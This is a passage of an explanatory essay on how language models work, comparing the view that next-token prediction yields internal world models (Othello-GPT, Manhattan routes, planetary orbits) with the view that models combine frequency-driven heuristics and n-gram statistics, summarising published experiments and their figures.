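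If a model has outside memory, such as a file it can write to and read from later, the contents of that memory help determine what comes next, so they are part of the state. With a file of unlimited size, the number of states is infinite and the theorem does not apply. Shalizi's reading list includes a proof by Dale Schuurmans that a language model with added memory is computationally universal, meaning it can carry out any procedure that a computer can. Real disks are finite, so an actual installation is still a finite-state machine, as is the computer it runs on.

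## The view that predicting text forces a network to model what produced it

On this view, a network that predicts text well enough ends up with an internal model of whatever produced the text. For example, the surest way to predict the token after "36+59=" is to add the two numbers. The view holds that much of text is similar, because people write while they calculate, play games or report events. Researchers often call the internal model a "world model", even when it covers only a board game.

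### The argument from prediction

The process that produces a text is always in some state, and that state limits what can come next. In a sum, the state includes the carry, and in the record of a chess game, it is the position on the board. A predictor that tracks the state should therefore have a lower loss than one that does not. Since training lowers the loss, it should lead towards a network that tracks the state.

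Shalizi's notes describe a process simple enough that we can check this by hand. It writes 0s and 1s and has two states, A and B. In A, it writes 0 or 1 with equal probability. After a 0 it stays in A, and after a 1 it moves to B, where it always writes another 1 and returns to A. The 1s therefore come in blocks of even length. Predicting the next symbol as well as possible requires one bit of memory, which records whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is odd or even. The table gives the average loss per symbol for the best predictor of each kind.

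| What the predictor uses | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Only the overall frequencies of 0 and 1 | 0.637 |
| The last symbol | 0.606 |
| The last ten symbols | 0.468 |
| The state, A or B | 0.462 |

Tracking the state gives the lowest loss, which the argument depends on. But a table of ten-symbol contexts comes within 0.006 of that loss, and nothing in the table represents A or B. Shalizi points out that a Markov model can keep improving this way by using ever longer contexts, each of which acts as a special rule. Once these rules predict well, learning a model of the process can reduce the loss only slightly.

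### What Shalizi and Crutchfield proved

*Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2001) makes the link between prediction and state exact. It puts two histories in the same causal state if every possible future has the same probability after both. In the process above, the histories 0 and 011 belong together because both leave it in A, while 01 leaves it in B. No summary of the past predicts the future better than the causal state. Another summary that predicts equally well may split a causal state into smaller groups, but it can't mix histories from different causal states, except for some that have probability zero. Shalizi's overview *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* therefore describes any other optimal predictor as the causal states in disguise.

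Training scores only the next symbol, while causal states concern the whole future. A corollary in the 2001 paper, which Shalizi restates in his notes, shows that a predictor gives the right probabilities for continuations of any length if it meets two conditions. It must give the right probabilities for the next symbol, and it must be able to compute its new state from its old state and the latest symbol alone. It can then predict longer continuations by repeating the same correct step for each symbol.

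A transformer probably doesn't meet the condition on updating, because it passes no compact state from one token to the next. The corollary does apply if the whole context window counts as the state, as it does when the model is described as a Markov chain. But the window is only a list of tokens, so the corollary then gives no reason to expect the network to represent a game board or an arithmetic carry.

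Another problem is that the condition on the next symbol requires exactly right probabilities, which trained networks only approximate. The proofs also assume a process whose statistics stay the same over time, which is questionable for human writing. The mathematics therefore gives a reason to look for a model of the process in a trained network, but it doesn't guarantee that one is there.

### Othello-GPT

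In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) looked for such a model in a network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Each disc a player places must trap a line of opposing discs between it and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal depends on the colours of discs across the board, which can change many times.

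The network, Othello-GPT, was an eight-layer transformer with 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start. It received no rules, no picture of the board and no information about which squares are neighbours. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games. The version trained on random games chose an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time in games it had not seen.

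To test whether the network had memorized games, the researchers retrained it without any that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent, so memorized move sequences can't explain the result.

They then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict from the network's internal activity whether each square was empty, black or white. Always answering "empty" gives an error rate of 47 per cent. As a control, they also trained probes on a copy of the network with random parameters, since even random arithmetic preserves some information about the moves. The error rates below are from the layer where the probes made the fewest errors.

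| Network | Illegal top move | Linear probe error | Nonlinear probe error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 93.29% | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 5.17% | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 0.01% | 20.4% | 1.7% |

A linear probe, which can only form weighted sums, did little better on the trained networks than on the control. A nonlinear probe, itself a small neural network, read the board almost perfectly from the network trained on random games.

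A probe can find information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also tested whether changing that information would change the network's predictions. For a game in progress, they adjusted the internal activity until the probe indicated a different disc on one chosen square. They left the move list and the parameters unchanged. After the network finished its computation, they compared its most probable moves with the moves that would be legal with that disc changed, counting both wrong and missing moves as errors. Over 1,000 positions that can occur in play, the network averaged 0.12 errors. Without the edit, it averaged 2.68 errors against the same legal moves.

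Another 1,000 edited boards could not arise in any legal game. On these, the average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06. This is the paper's most impressive result, because no training game could have contained an example of what follows such a board.

### A simpler code for the board

Because the probe had to be nonlinear, it might have been computing part of the board state itself rather than reading it from the network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) largely removed this doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than as black or white. With these labels, a linear probe classified 99.6 per cent of squares correctly, compared with 75 per cent for black and white. This encoding suits the task because the rule for a legal move, stated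 in terms of "mine" and "yours", is the same for both players.

It also made editing much easier. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, Nanda and colleagues added a single vector to the activity in each layer, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. They erased a disc by adding the vector for "empty", which reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

Othello-GPT has eight layers, too few to update the board after every move as a person would. Nanda and colleagues note that a transformer would need as many layers as there are moves to do that, up to 60. The board also doesn't explain all of the network's predictions. From about the middle of the game, the correct set of legal moves increasingly often appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board. Editing the board still changed the predictions late in the game, with 0.112 errors on average. The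 researchers conclude that the network may find legal moves in more than one way, including simpler ways that suffice when few squares are empty.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models, including GPT-2, Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99 per cent accuracy in matching internal features to the board without labelled examples, and found very similar features across the models. They consider this much stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier studies. The results make it unlikely that the board representation is peculiar to one network. But they are further evidence that the information is present, and critics had already questioned whether its presence is enough to establish a world model.

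### Same place, same continuations

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show how a predictor can choose legal moves without tracking anything. Their example is a game of Connect 4 on a board with seven columns and 1,000 rows, played until the board is full. A program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of states, because columns are rarely full. They prove that a predictor has the right structure if it gets the set of legal next tokens exactly right after every history, but the Connect 4 program shows that a predictor can come close to this standard without having any of that structure.

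Their own tests use longer continuations. For the compression test, they find two histories that lead to the same state and check whether the network accepts the same continuations after both. For the distinction test, they take histories that lead to different states and check whether the network separates the continuations that are legal in only one of them. A network "accepts" a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above 1 per cent.

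They applied the tests to directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training text gave a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as "east" or "north". One network learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and one from random walks. The networks did very well by ordinary standards. The first network produced the shortest possible route for 97 per cent of new pairs of places.

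| Training routes | Legal next turn | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinctions that are real | Real distinctions found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The probe results resemble those from Othello-GPT, but the compression scores are poor. The compression test is strict. A pair of histories fails if any of 30 sampled continuations fails, so a score of 0.10 doesn't mean that nine tenths of the map is wrong. The distinction scores also somewhat penalize the networks trained on shortest routes for predicting well. A turn away from the destination is legal, but it should almost never occur in text like their training data, so a good predictor would reject it. This problem doesn't apply to the network trained on random walks,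 which still failed the compression test for half of the states.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map that each network's routes imply. Their program added a false street only when a route could not otherwise continue. The map from the random-walk network contained streets labelled "north-west" that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. When they put random errors into correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional slips don't account for the false streets.

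The faults mattered when the network had to take detours. For the network trained on shortest routes, replacing 1 per cent of turns with random legal ones reduced the share of valid routes from 99 to 69 per cent. The network trained on random walks still completed 97 per cent of its routes when half of its turns were replaced.

One version of Othello-GPT fails the same tests and the other passes. The version trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression and failed quickly when Vafa and colleagues replaced some of its moves, while the version trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression and at least 0.99 on distinction. Nanda and colleagues edited the version trained on random games, so the best-known example of a world model passes its critics' test. Expert games and shortest routes leave out most of what the rules allow, which is probably why the networks trained on them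 learned less about the rules.

The evidence is weaker for large language models. Vafa and colleagues tested several models from 2023 and 2024 on puzzles about the seating of three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but it often judged the same new statement differently after two sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible. Its compression score, which measures this kind of consistency, was only 0.21.

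### Orbits without gravitation

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ask whether a network can use what it has learned for a new task. They compare this to the step from Kepler, who could predict where the planets would be, to Newton, whose law of gravitation explained the orbits and much else. They trained a transformer on planetary positions from 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems were nearly perfect, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error.

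They then trained the network a little further to predict the force on a planet. Given 1 per cent of the true forces in our solar system as examples, it predicted the rest poorly. In a larger experiment with 10,000 systems, they had a program search for the formula that best fitted the network's answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*r*², the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, including cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)). When it searched the answers of a simple method that had the true masses and distances, it found Newton's law every time.

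Part of this failure is unsurprising, because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit. A perfect predictor of positions doesn't need the mass, but the force depends on it. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two true forces from every test system in the further training. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the formula was still wrong. In the test on our own solar system, they scaled the forces within each orbit, so the planet's mass made no difference. The network could have computed the distances from the coordinates it received, so this is the clearest failure of the three.

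In the paper's Othello test, the researchers randomly labeled boards 0 or 1, trained each network on 100 examples, and checked whether it gave the same answer for different move orders that lead to the same board. The transformer scored 0.70 out of 1, about the same as a transformer with no previous training on the game. All five kinds of network were more likely to confuse two boards when the same moves were legal on both. The networks seem to have recovered enough of the board to predict the next move, which was the only task in their original training.

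With many more examples, however, previous training helped a great deal. It raised the transformer's accuracy from 75 to 96 per cent when the task was to tell which colour had more discs. The network had therefore learned something useful about the board, even though it didn't rely on the board when it had only 100 examples.

Older designs, which unlike the transformer carry a state from step to step and update it recursively, did better than the transformer at following a marker along a line of five positions. The best of them scored 0.78 for treating equal positions alike, and the transformer scored 0.48. This fits the theory, but the older designs did not have the same advantage in Othello.

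Vafa and colleagues ran a small version of the force experiment on three 2025 chat models, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's positions and ten force values, with no indication that the values were forces. Most predictions were poor, but this is weak evidence about what the models had learned, because the test used only five solar systems and gave the models so little information about the task.

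### What would decide the question

Shalizi recommends the 2024 tests because many other methods can at best show that a network has learned something correlated with the right structure in data like its training text. A decisive experiment has to separate the structure from its correlates. The Othello edits come close to doing this, but their effects were measured only on the next move.

A stronger version of the experiment would edit one square and let the network finish the game. The experimenters would have to repeat the edit at each later position, because a transformer reads the original moves again at every step. If the network has a model of the board, its later moves should also be legal on the edited board. The same edit should have the same effect after any two move lists that lead to the same position. A network further trained to count discs should change its count to match the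 edit. If the next move changes but the later moves and the count do not, the edited feature is only an aid to predicting the next move.

Nobody can list the states of the process that produces ordinary text like novels or news reports, so researchers can run such an experiment only on parts of language whose rules they can write down, such as games, street directions and sums.

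## The view that a language model combines many partial rules

A third view is that a trained network is somewhere between a table of sequences and an exact procedure. On this view, training produces many heuristics, which are partial rules that are right for some inputs and narrow down the answer for others. Each heuristic raises the scores of some tokens, and these increases add up. The right token usually gets the highest total when the training text contained many similar cases, but the result is unreliable when there were few.

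### Adding without carrying

Suppose a network has three heuristics, invented here for illustration, that respond to "36+59=". The first responds to a 6 and a 9 in the units places and adds 3 to the score of every number ending in 5. The second responds to one number in the thirties and another in the fifties, and adds 2 to the score of every number from 80 to 98. The third responds to 36 next to a number from 55 to 59, and adds 2 to the score of every number from 91 to 95. The table compares four candidate answers, using the usual exponential formula to convert scores into probabilities.

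| Candidate | Ends in 5 | From 80 to 98 | From 91 to 95 | Total score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 0.84 |
| 85 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0.11 |
| 94 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.04 |
| 83 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.01 |

None of these rules carries a 1, but together they favor the right answer by a wide margin. Without the third rule, 95 and 85 would tie. The network would learn that rule only if its training text had enough sums of this kind, so its accuracy would depend on how common such sums are there.

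Researchers who traced addition circuits in language models described what they found as a "bag of heuristics". This view can also be tested without examining the network's internals. If a model relies on heuristics fitted to its training text, it should do better on common tasks than on equally difficult rare ones, and better when the right answer is a common piece of text.

People who hold some version of this view draw different conclusions from it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that networks trained on examples don't reliably learn rules that hold for every value of a variable, as the column rule of addition does. He wants engineers to join networks to symbolic programs, which apply such rules exactly. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell stresses robustness. She considers a high score weak evidence of an ability unless the model still scores well after the questions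 are changed in ways that shouldn't matter. The three groups whose experiments follow made changes of this kind, and they disagree about how much the results prove.

### Common tasks and common answers

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, start from what training rewards. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an output given an input is proportional to the product of two factors:

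P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor measures how well the output fits the input, and the second measures how common the output is as text. The researchers claim only that a network should behave as if it computed the two factors separately, not that it does.

One of their tests used a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "owl" becomes "bjy" and "own" becomes "bja". They asked GPT-4 to decode a sentence with the odd ending "building a bridge of their owl?" Suppose the model has learned the cipher imperfectly, so it gives "bjy" a probability of 0.95 if the word is "owl" and 0.01 if it is "own". Suppose also that "own" is 10,000 times as likely as "owl" after those words. Multiplying the probabilities then makes "own" about 105 times as likely as "owl". These numbers are invented, but GPT-4 did write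 "own". An exact decoder gives "bjy" a probability of zero if the word is "own", so how common "own" is makes no difference.

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, most of which have a simple procedure that works equally well on every input. The table gives some of GPT-4's results. The first four rows vary how common the task is, and the last three keep the task the same but vary how likely the right answer is as a piece of text.

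| Task | Common version or likely answer | Rare version or unlikely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | 82% (shift of 1) | 2% (shift of 2) |
| Join letters from a list of words | 76% (first letters) | 3% (second letters) |
| Sort words | 80% (alphabetical) | 32% (reverse alphabetical) |
| Apply a formula to a number | 33% (× 9/5, + 32) | 0% (× 7/5, + 31) |
| Decode a shift of 13 | 51% | 13% |
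| Reverse the order of words | 97% | 53% |
| Translate from Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |

The cipher results are the strongest evidence. GPT-4 scored 76 per cent on a shift of 3 and at least 50 per cent on a shift of 13, which people use online to hide spoilers. It also succeeded on a shift of 1, but scored below 3 per cent on each of the other 22 shifts. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common in a large sample of web text. A system that moved each letter back by the stated number of places would not succeed on 1 and 3 but fail on 2. Frequency doesn't fully explain the scores, because 13 is by far the most common shift in the sample, yet GPT-4 did better on 1 and 3.

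GPT-4 was much better at sorting words into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order, and web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often. For numbers, ascending and descending order are about equally common in text, and GPT-4 scored 82 per cent and 80 per cent respectively, so sorting in reverse was not itself the difficulty.

GPT-4's accuracy at counting characters correlates more strongly with how often the correct number appears in web text than with the number's size. McCoy and colleagues gave the models lists of 1 to 100 items to count. For GPT-4's character counts, the rank correlation with accuracy was 0.88 for frequency and 0.76 for size. In one example, GPT-4 was shown 29 letters and answered 30.

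GPT-4's errors also fit this view. Where it handled the cipher fairly well, its mistakes were close to the right answer. With a shift of 10, it sometimes ignored the input and produced a famous line, once the opening of Hamlet's soliloquy. When the match between input and output has little influence, the result depends mostly on how common the output is.

McCoy and colleagues claim that some cases are harder for these models than others, not that the models can't do them. Asking the models to work step by step made their decoding much more accurate, but accuracy was still highest for the common shifts.

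### Familiar tasks under altered rules

If a model has learned a general procedure, a small change to the rules should not hurt it much. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested this with eleven tasks, including chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped and a version of the programming language Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. The simplest task was two-digit addition in number bases other than 10.

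In base 9 the digits run from 0 to 8, and a column carries when it reaches nine. To add 36 and 58, start with the units: 6 + 8 = 14, which is one nine plus 5, so the answer ends in 5 and 1 carries. The next column gives 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, which is one nine plus 0, so the answer is 105. In base 10, 36 + 58 is 94. An engineer could convert the calculator described earlier to base 9 by changing only the adder's correction circuit, which would have to detect results above eight instead of nine and add seven instead of six.

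GPT-4 did not adapt nearly so well.

| Base | Answer only | With step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.3% | 60.2% |
| 9 | 23.4% | 38.6% |
| 10 | 100.0% | 98.2% |
| 11 | 38.4% | 56.5% |
| 16 | 63.0% | 74.0% |

A model might fail because it misreads the instruction. To check this, Wu and colleagues also asked the model for the next whole number after a given one, which tests whether it knows when to carry. GPT-4 got 90 per cent of these right in base 9, so misunderstanding explains only a small part of the drop.

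The altered tasks may also be harder in themselves. The researchers concede that no objective measure of difficulty may exist, and that sums in base 9 have slightly more digits on average than sums in base 10. But sums in base 8 have even more digits, and GPT-4 did far better on those than on sums in base 9. Programmers often use bases 8 and 16 and hardly ever use 9 or 11, so familiarity fits the results better than difficulty does.

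Still, guessing among so many possible answers would score far below 23 per cent. Adding sixteen worked examples to the prompt also raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 from 38.6 to 88.4 per cent. A store of base-10 answers could not produce this improvement, so the network must have had some procedure it could adapt. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model, in varying proportions. This seems right for the models they tested, and it is a weaker claim than saying that such models only recite.

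### Changed names, changed numbers and five small kiwis

The strongest claim comes from Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*. They took 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems, and turned each into a template with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled each template 50 times to make 50 versions of the 100-question test. They then tested 25 models on these versions, mostly small open ones, along with OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1-mini and o1-preview.

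Scores varied from version to version, by more than 12 percentage points for Gemma2-9B and about 15 for Phi-3.5-mini. Changing only the names affected scores less than changing the numbers. Most models did better on the original questions than on the new versions, perhaps because some of the originals were in their training data, but this difference was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama3-8B.

A further test added a clause that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model, by over 65 per cent in the worst case, and the drop was also significant for o1-preview.

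The kiwi error is what a heuristic would produce. School problems rarely mention a number that the solution doesn't need, so "use every number" is a good rule for almost all of them. "But" followed by a smaller quantity often signals subtraction. Mirzadeh and colleagues similarly found that models tended to treat a mention of a discount as multiplication, whatever the context. Showing models eight solved versions of the same question that lacked the extra clause did not restore the scores of several stronger models, though it helped some weaker ones a good deal.

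Mirzadeh and colleagues go too far when they infer from these results that current models can't do genuine logical reasoning and instead imitate steps from their training data. A model that solves most versions of a problem with new numbers is doing something more general than repeating the steps of one solution. Failing on some inputs doesn't show that the model lacks such a procedure, since the procedure may just be unreliable.

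### The same changes on a calculator and a table

A calculator's answer doesn't depend on how common a number is, because its circuits don't use frequency. It gives 95 for 36 + 59 whether people write 95 often or never. The comparison is a little unfair for the kiwi problem, since a person has to turn the story into 44 + 58 + 88 before the calculator can do anything. The calculator avoids the error only because the person has already decided to ignore the five small kiwis.

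An n-gram table has the same weaknesses as these language models in a more extreme form, because it contains only frequencies. The trigram table from the five-line corpus favoured 83 after "59=" only because 83 had followed it most often. Asking for base 9 in the prompt would not change the answer, because the instruction would be outside the few tokens that the table uses. A new name or number within those tokens could leave the program with no matching entry. It could decode a shift cipher of 2 only for sequences that its corpus contained alongside their solutions.

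The language models fall between the two machines on all these tests. This is compatible with the models using a large set of heuristics, but doesn't prove that they do. A network with a general decoding procedure that makes random errors would also favour common answers, because it could use word frequency to resolve uncertain letters. But a general procedure should work for every shift, so this explanation doesn't account as easily for the failure at a shift of 2. The models' better performance on common tasks is therefore stronger evidence for heuristics than their tendency to favour common answers.

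### Chance variation and human error

Part of the evidence from GSM-Symbolic is weaker than it looks, because scores on a test of 100 questions are noisy. If a model has an 80 per cent chance of getting each question right, independently of the others, the standard deviation of its score is √(0.8 × 0.2 × 100), or 4 points. The best and worst scores on 50 such tests will then differ by about 18 points on average. The reported gaps of 12 and 15 points are smaller than this, so they don't show that the models have any fragility beyond their ordinary rate of mistakes.

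The drop from the original questions to the new versions also needs careful interpretation. Most of the 25 models showed it, but their results are not fully independent because they all answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to have slightly easier numbers, every model would score higher on them. Neither point explains the much larger losses from the irrelevant clause, or a fall from 100 to 23 per cent over a thousand sums.

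People are sensitive to some of the same changes. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment in which readers of "The mother gave the candle the daughter" often took it to mean that the daughter received the candle. They expect that people who decoded the sentence about the owl would also tend to write "own". Bilingual people do some arithmetic better in the language they learned it in, and people generally improve more at a task they practice than at a new one.

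McCoy and colleagues think that people would be less sensitive than the models, because a person who can undo a shift of 3 can usually undo a shift of 2 by the same method. Wu and colleagues suppose that people can handle altered rules if they have enough time. Both expectations are plausible, but neither group tested people on its tasks, so the results show how these models differ from a calculator much more clearly than how they differ from a person.

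### What changed with a reasoning model

The models in the two 2023 studies are now old. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of their tests on it in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024).

The effect of how common a task is shrank the most. GPT-4 had scored only 3 per cent when joining the second letters of words, while o1-preview scored 99.9 per cent on that task and 100 per cent when joining first letters. o1-preview scored similarly on the common and rare variants in all five original pairs of tasks. Scores this close to 100 per cent can hide a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview was better at sorting the words into alphabetical order than into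 reverse order. It was also better at decoding text shifted by 13 letters than text shifted by 12, except when the answer was a likely sentence.

o1-preview was still more accurate when the answer was more likely. On shift ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely sentences to 92 per cent for the most likely. It also used more tokens in its hidden working when the answer was unlikely. For the cipher and letter-joining tasks, it used far more tokens on the rare versions than on the common ones, even where its accuracy was almost the same. This was not true of the other three tasks.

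McCoy and colleagues suggest two possible causes. o1 still writes its working one token at a time, so each step may favour common text. If it also chooses among several lines of working, it may select one that leads to a more plausible answer. The researchers could not test either idea because OpenAI has not published how o1 works in detail.

No one seems to have published a repeat of the cipher, base-9 or kiwi tests on the leading models of 2025 and 2026. Much stronger systems have replaced o1-preview, so its error rates can't be used to predict theirs. A useful repeat would need tasks hard enough to keep scores below 100 per cent, and would also test people on the same questions.

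McCoy and colleagues propose several remedies, including adding components that don't use probabilities, such as a module that runs Python code. Marcus recommends something similar. A program that shifts letters back by two places decodes "owl" as reliably as "own", if the network writes the program correctly and copies the message into it exactly.

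## How much of a model's output can be reproduced by counting word sequences

Some of a network's partial rules may just be statistics of short word sequences, for example that "Princess of" is usually followed by "Wales". Anyone who has the training text can compute these statistics without a network and compare them with a transformer's predictions. Most large developers don't release their training text, so the closest comparisons use small models.

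### Matching predictions to counts

In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) trained a transformer with 160 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that GPT-4 wrote, and one with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia. For each prediction, he looked for a counting rule that gave probabilities similar to the model's.

A rule takes up to seven of the most recent tokens and either keeps each one, drops it as if it weren't there, or replaces it with a wildcard that matches any token. The rule then calculates probabilities from counts, as an n-gram model does, but uses the resulting pattern instead of the exact tokens.

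Wildcards pool evidence from phrases that differ in one word, such as "the tired dog" and "the furry dog". In one story, the transformer's top prediction after "Roxy loved to" was "play". The closest rule matched a full stop, a wildcard in place of "Roxy", and "loved to". Its top prediction was also "play", though the story continued with "climb".

The five-line corpus of sums gives these results for "36+59=":

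| What the rule does | Pattern | Most frequent next token |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps all four tokens | 36 + 59 = | No match |
| Keeps the last three | + 59 = | 83 |
| Replaces 59 with a wildcard | 36 + (any) = | 48 |
| Keeps only the equals sign | = | 83 |
| Keeps only 36 | 36 | + |

None of Nguyen's rules would make 95 the top choice here, because 95 never follows another token in that corpus. A network that answered correctly would therefore have a different top choice from every rule.

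With seven tokens of context, there are 378 rules. For each prediction, Nguyen tried them all and picked the one whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's. On stories and articles that were not in the training data, the best rule often gave the same most likely token as the transformer.

| Rules to choose from | Agreement on children's stories | Agreement on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed rule: the longest recent context with a match | 56.7% | 43.9% |
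| Recent contexts of any length up to seven | 65.2% | 52.7% |
| The same, with the option to drop tokens | 71.2% | 59.0% |
| The same, with the option of wildcards | 78.9% | 67.7% |

### Choosing the rule after the answer

Nguyen obtained the 79 per cent figure by choosing each rule after seeing the transformer's probabilities. A text generator built from these rules would have to choose among them without that information. The fixed rule in the first row can be used this way, but it agrees with the transformer only 57 per cent of the time on the stories.

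The other 22 points depend on choices that the counts don't explain. Picking one of 378 rules can convey up to 8.6 bits of information, while picking any token from the model's vocabulary of 32,678 takes 15 bits. Much of the answer could therefore be in the choice of rule. Nguyen points out the extreme case, a set that has, for every token, a rule that always predicts it. Picking the best rule from that set for each prediction would match any model 100 per cent of the time.

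To check for this, he measured the distance between the full sets of probabilities as half the sum of their absolute differences. This is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one set into the other. For the best rule it averaged 0.27 on the stories and 0.39 on Wikipedia, compared with 0.47 and 0.60 for the fixed rule. The richer rules fit better, but on average more than a quarter of the probability would still have to move to match the model.

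Nguyen calls his rules descriptions rather than explanations, since an explanation would let him predict which rule fits a given context. He trained the story model five times, each time with the text in a different order. In contexts where the five networks gave similar predictions, some rule usually came close to those predictions. This was true even for contexts that were rare in the training text, so frequency alone doesn't determine whether a rule comes close.

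Larger networks were no harder to match with these rules. Going from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters raised the share of correct next tokens on Wikipedia from 50.0 to 54.9 per cent, and agreement with the best rule rose from 63.8 to 65.0 per cent. These models are very small by current standards. Nguyen considers it clear that leading models go well beyond such rules, and gives the example of asking for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics.

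### From short contexts to long ones

Measured the same way, a network's predictions moved closer to those of counting rules of every length early in training. Later they moved away from those of rules that use four tokens or fewer, but kept getting closer to those of rules that use six or seven. The network seems to learn the statistics of short sequences first and then replace them with more specific ones.

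Nguyen trained a 1.4-billion-parameter network on the same stories ten times. By the end, its loss was still falling on those stories but rising on new ones. When he gave the network only the last few tokens of each context, the loss was rising on both. He concludes that the network was memorising long passages at the expense of what it had learned about short sequences. Developers could use a rising short-context loss on the training text as a warning sign, without setting any text aside for testing.

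### Counting without a limit on length

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) removed the short, seven-token limit on context. Its model finds the longest ending of the prompt that occurs anywhere in the corpus and counts which tokens followed it there. A table of sequences of every length would be far too large to store, so the model uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there.

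For the five-word corpus "the dog saw the cat", the sorted list is as follows.

| Position | Text from that position |
|---|---|
| 5 | cat |
| 2 | dog saw the cat |
| 3 | saw the cat |
| 4 | the cat |
| 1 | the dog saw the cat |

The program stores the corpus and the positions 5, 2, 3, 4, 1. The positions where "the" occurs are next to each other in the list, so the program only has to find the first and last of them, by repeatedly halving the list. Here it finds two occurrences, one followed by "cat" and the other by "dog". In a list of a trillion positions, each search takes about 40 halvings. For a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, the index takes 10 terabytes, while an ordinary table of five-token sequences would take 28 terabytes. Liu and colleagues indexed 5 trillion tokens.

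"Infini-gram: Scaling Unbounded n-gram Language Models to a Trillion Tokens" (Liu et al., 2024) describes a model that finds the longest match for the end of the prompt in a corpus and counts which tokens follow it. Its accuracy was tested with a corpus of 360 billion tokens, after documents that overlapped heavily with the test texts were removed. The model gave the actual next token a probability above one half in 47 per cent of cases, compared with 29 per cent for a 5-gram model. This rose to above 75 per cent when at least the last 15 tokens of the prompt had a match. In more than half of all cases, the corpus contained only one continuation of the matched text, and that continuation was correct three times out of four.

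The model is good at completing words and names that have already begun. Given the first piece of "hippopotamus", it supplies the rest, and after "educated at Tr" it supplies "inity College". It is poor at producing the first token of a name, which usually requires knowing a fact about the person or place. Removing the limit on sequence length does not help with an unseen sum such as "36+59=", because the program still has to fall back on "+59=".

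Liu and colleagues also mixed the counts with the predictions of neural models:

*P* = λ × *P*(counts) + (1 − λ) × *P*(network)

If the network gives the right token a probability of 0.1, the counts give it 1 and λ is 0.3, the mixture gives it 0.37. Mixing reduced perplexity by up to 73 per cent, and the reductions were large even for networks with 70 billion parameters. Where Meta's Llama 2 models gave the right token a very low probability, the counts still favoured it more than 20 per cent of the time, and about half the time when they included only one continuation.

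Adding these counts to Llama 2 helped more than it could have if the model had merely reproduced them. But Llama 2 was trained on a different corpus, so part of the gain may come from text that wasn't in its training data. The results are stronger evidence that exact records of long sequences contain useful information that a network of that size doesn't retain.

### Similar contexts and unrelated ones

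A nearest-neighbour language model does not need an exact match. It runs a trained network over the corpus and stores the vector that the network computes at each position, along with the token that came next. To continue a new text, it finds the stored vectors closest to the new text's vector and raises the probability of the tokens that followed them. In Shalizi's account, an ordinary language model does this implicitly.

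But such a model relies mostly on the network, which determines which contexts count as similar. For sums, that measure of similarity would already have to include addition. The model's success is therefore little evidence of how far counting alone can go.

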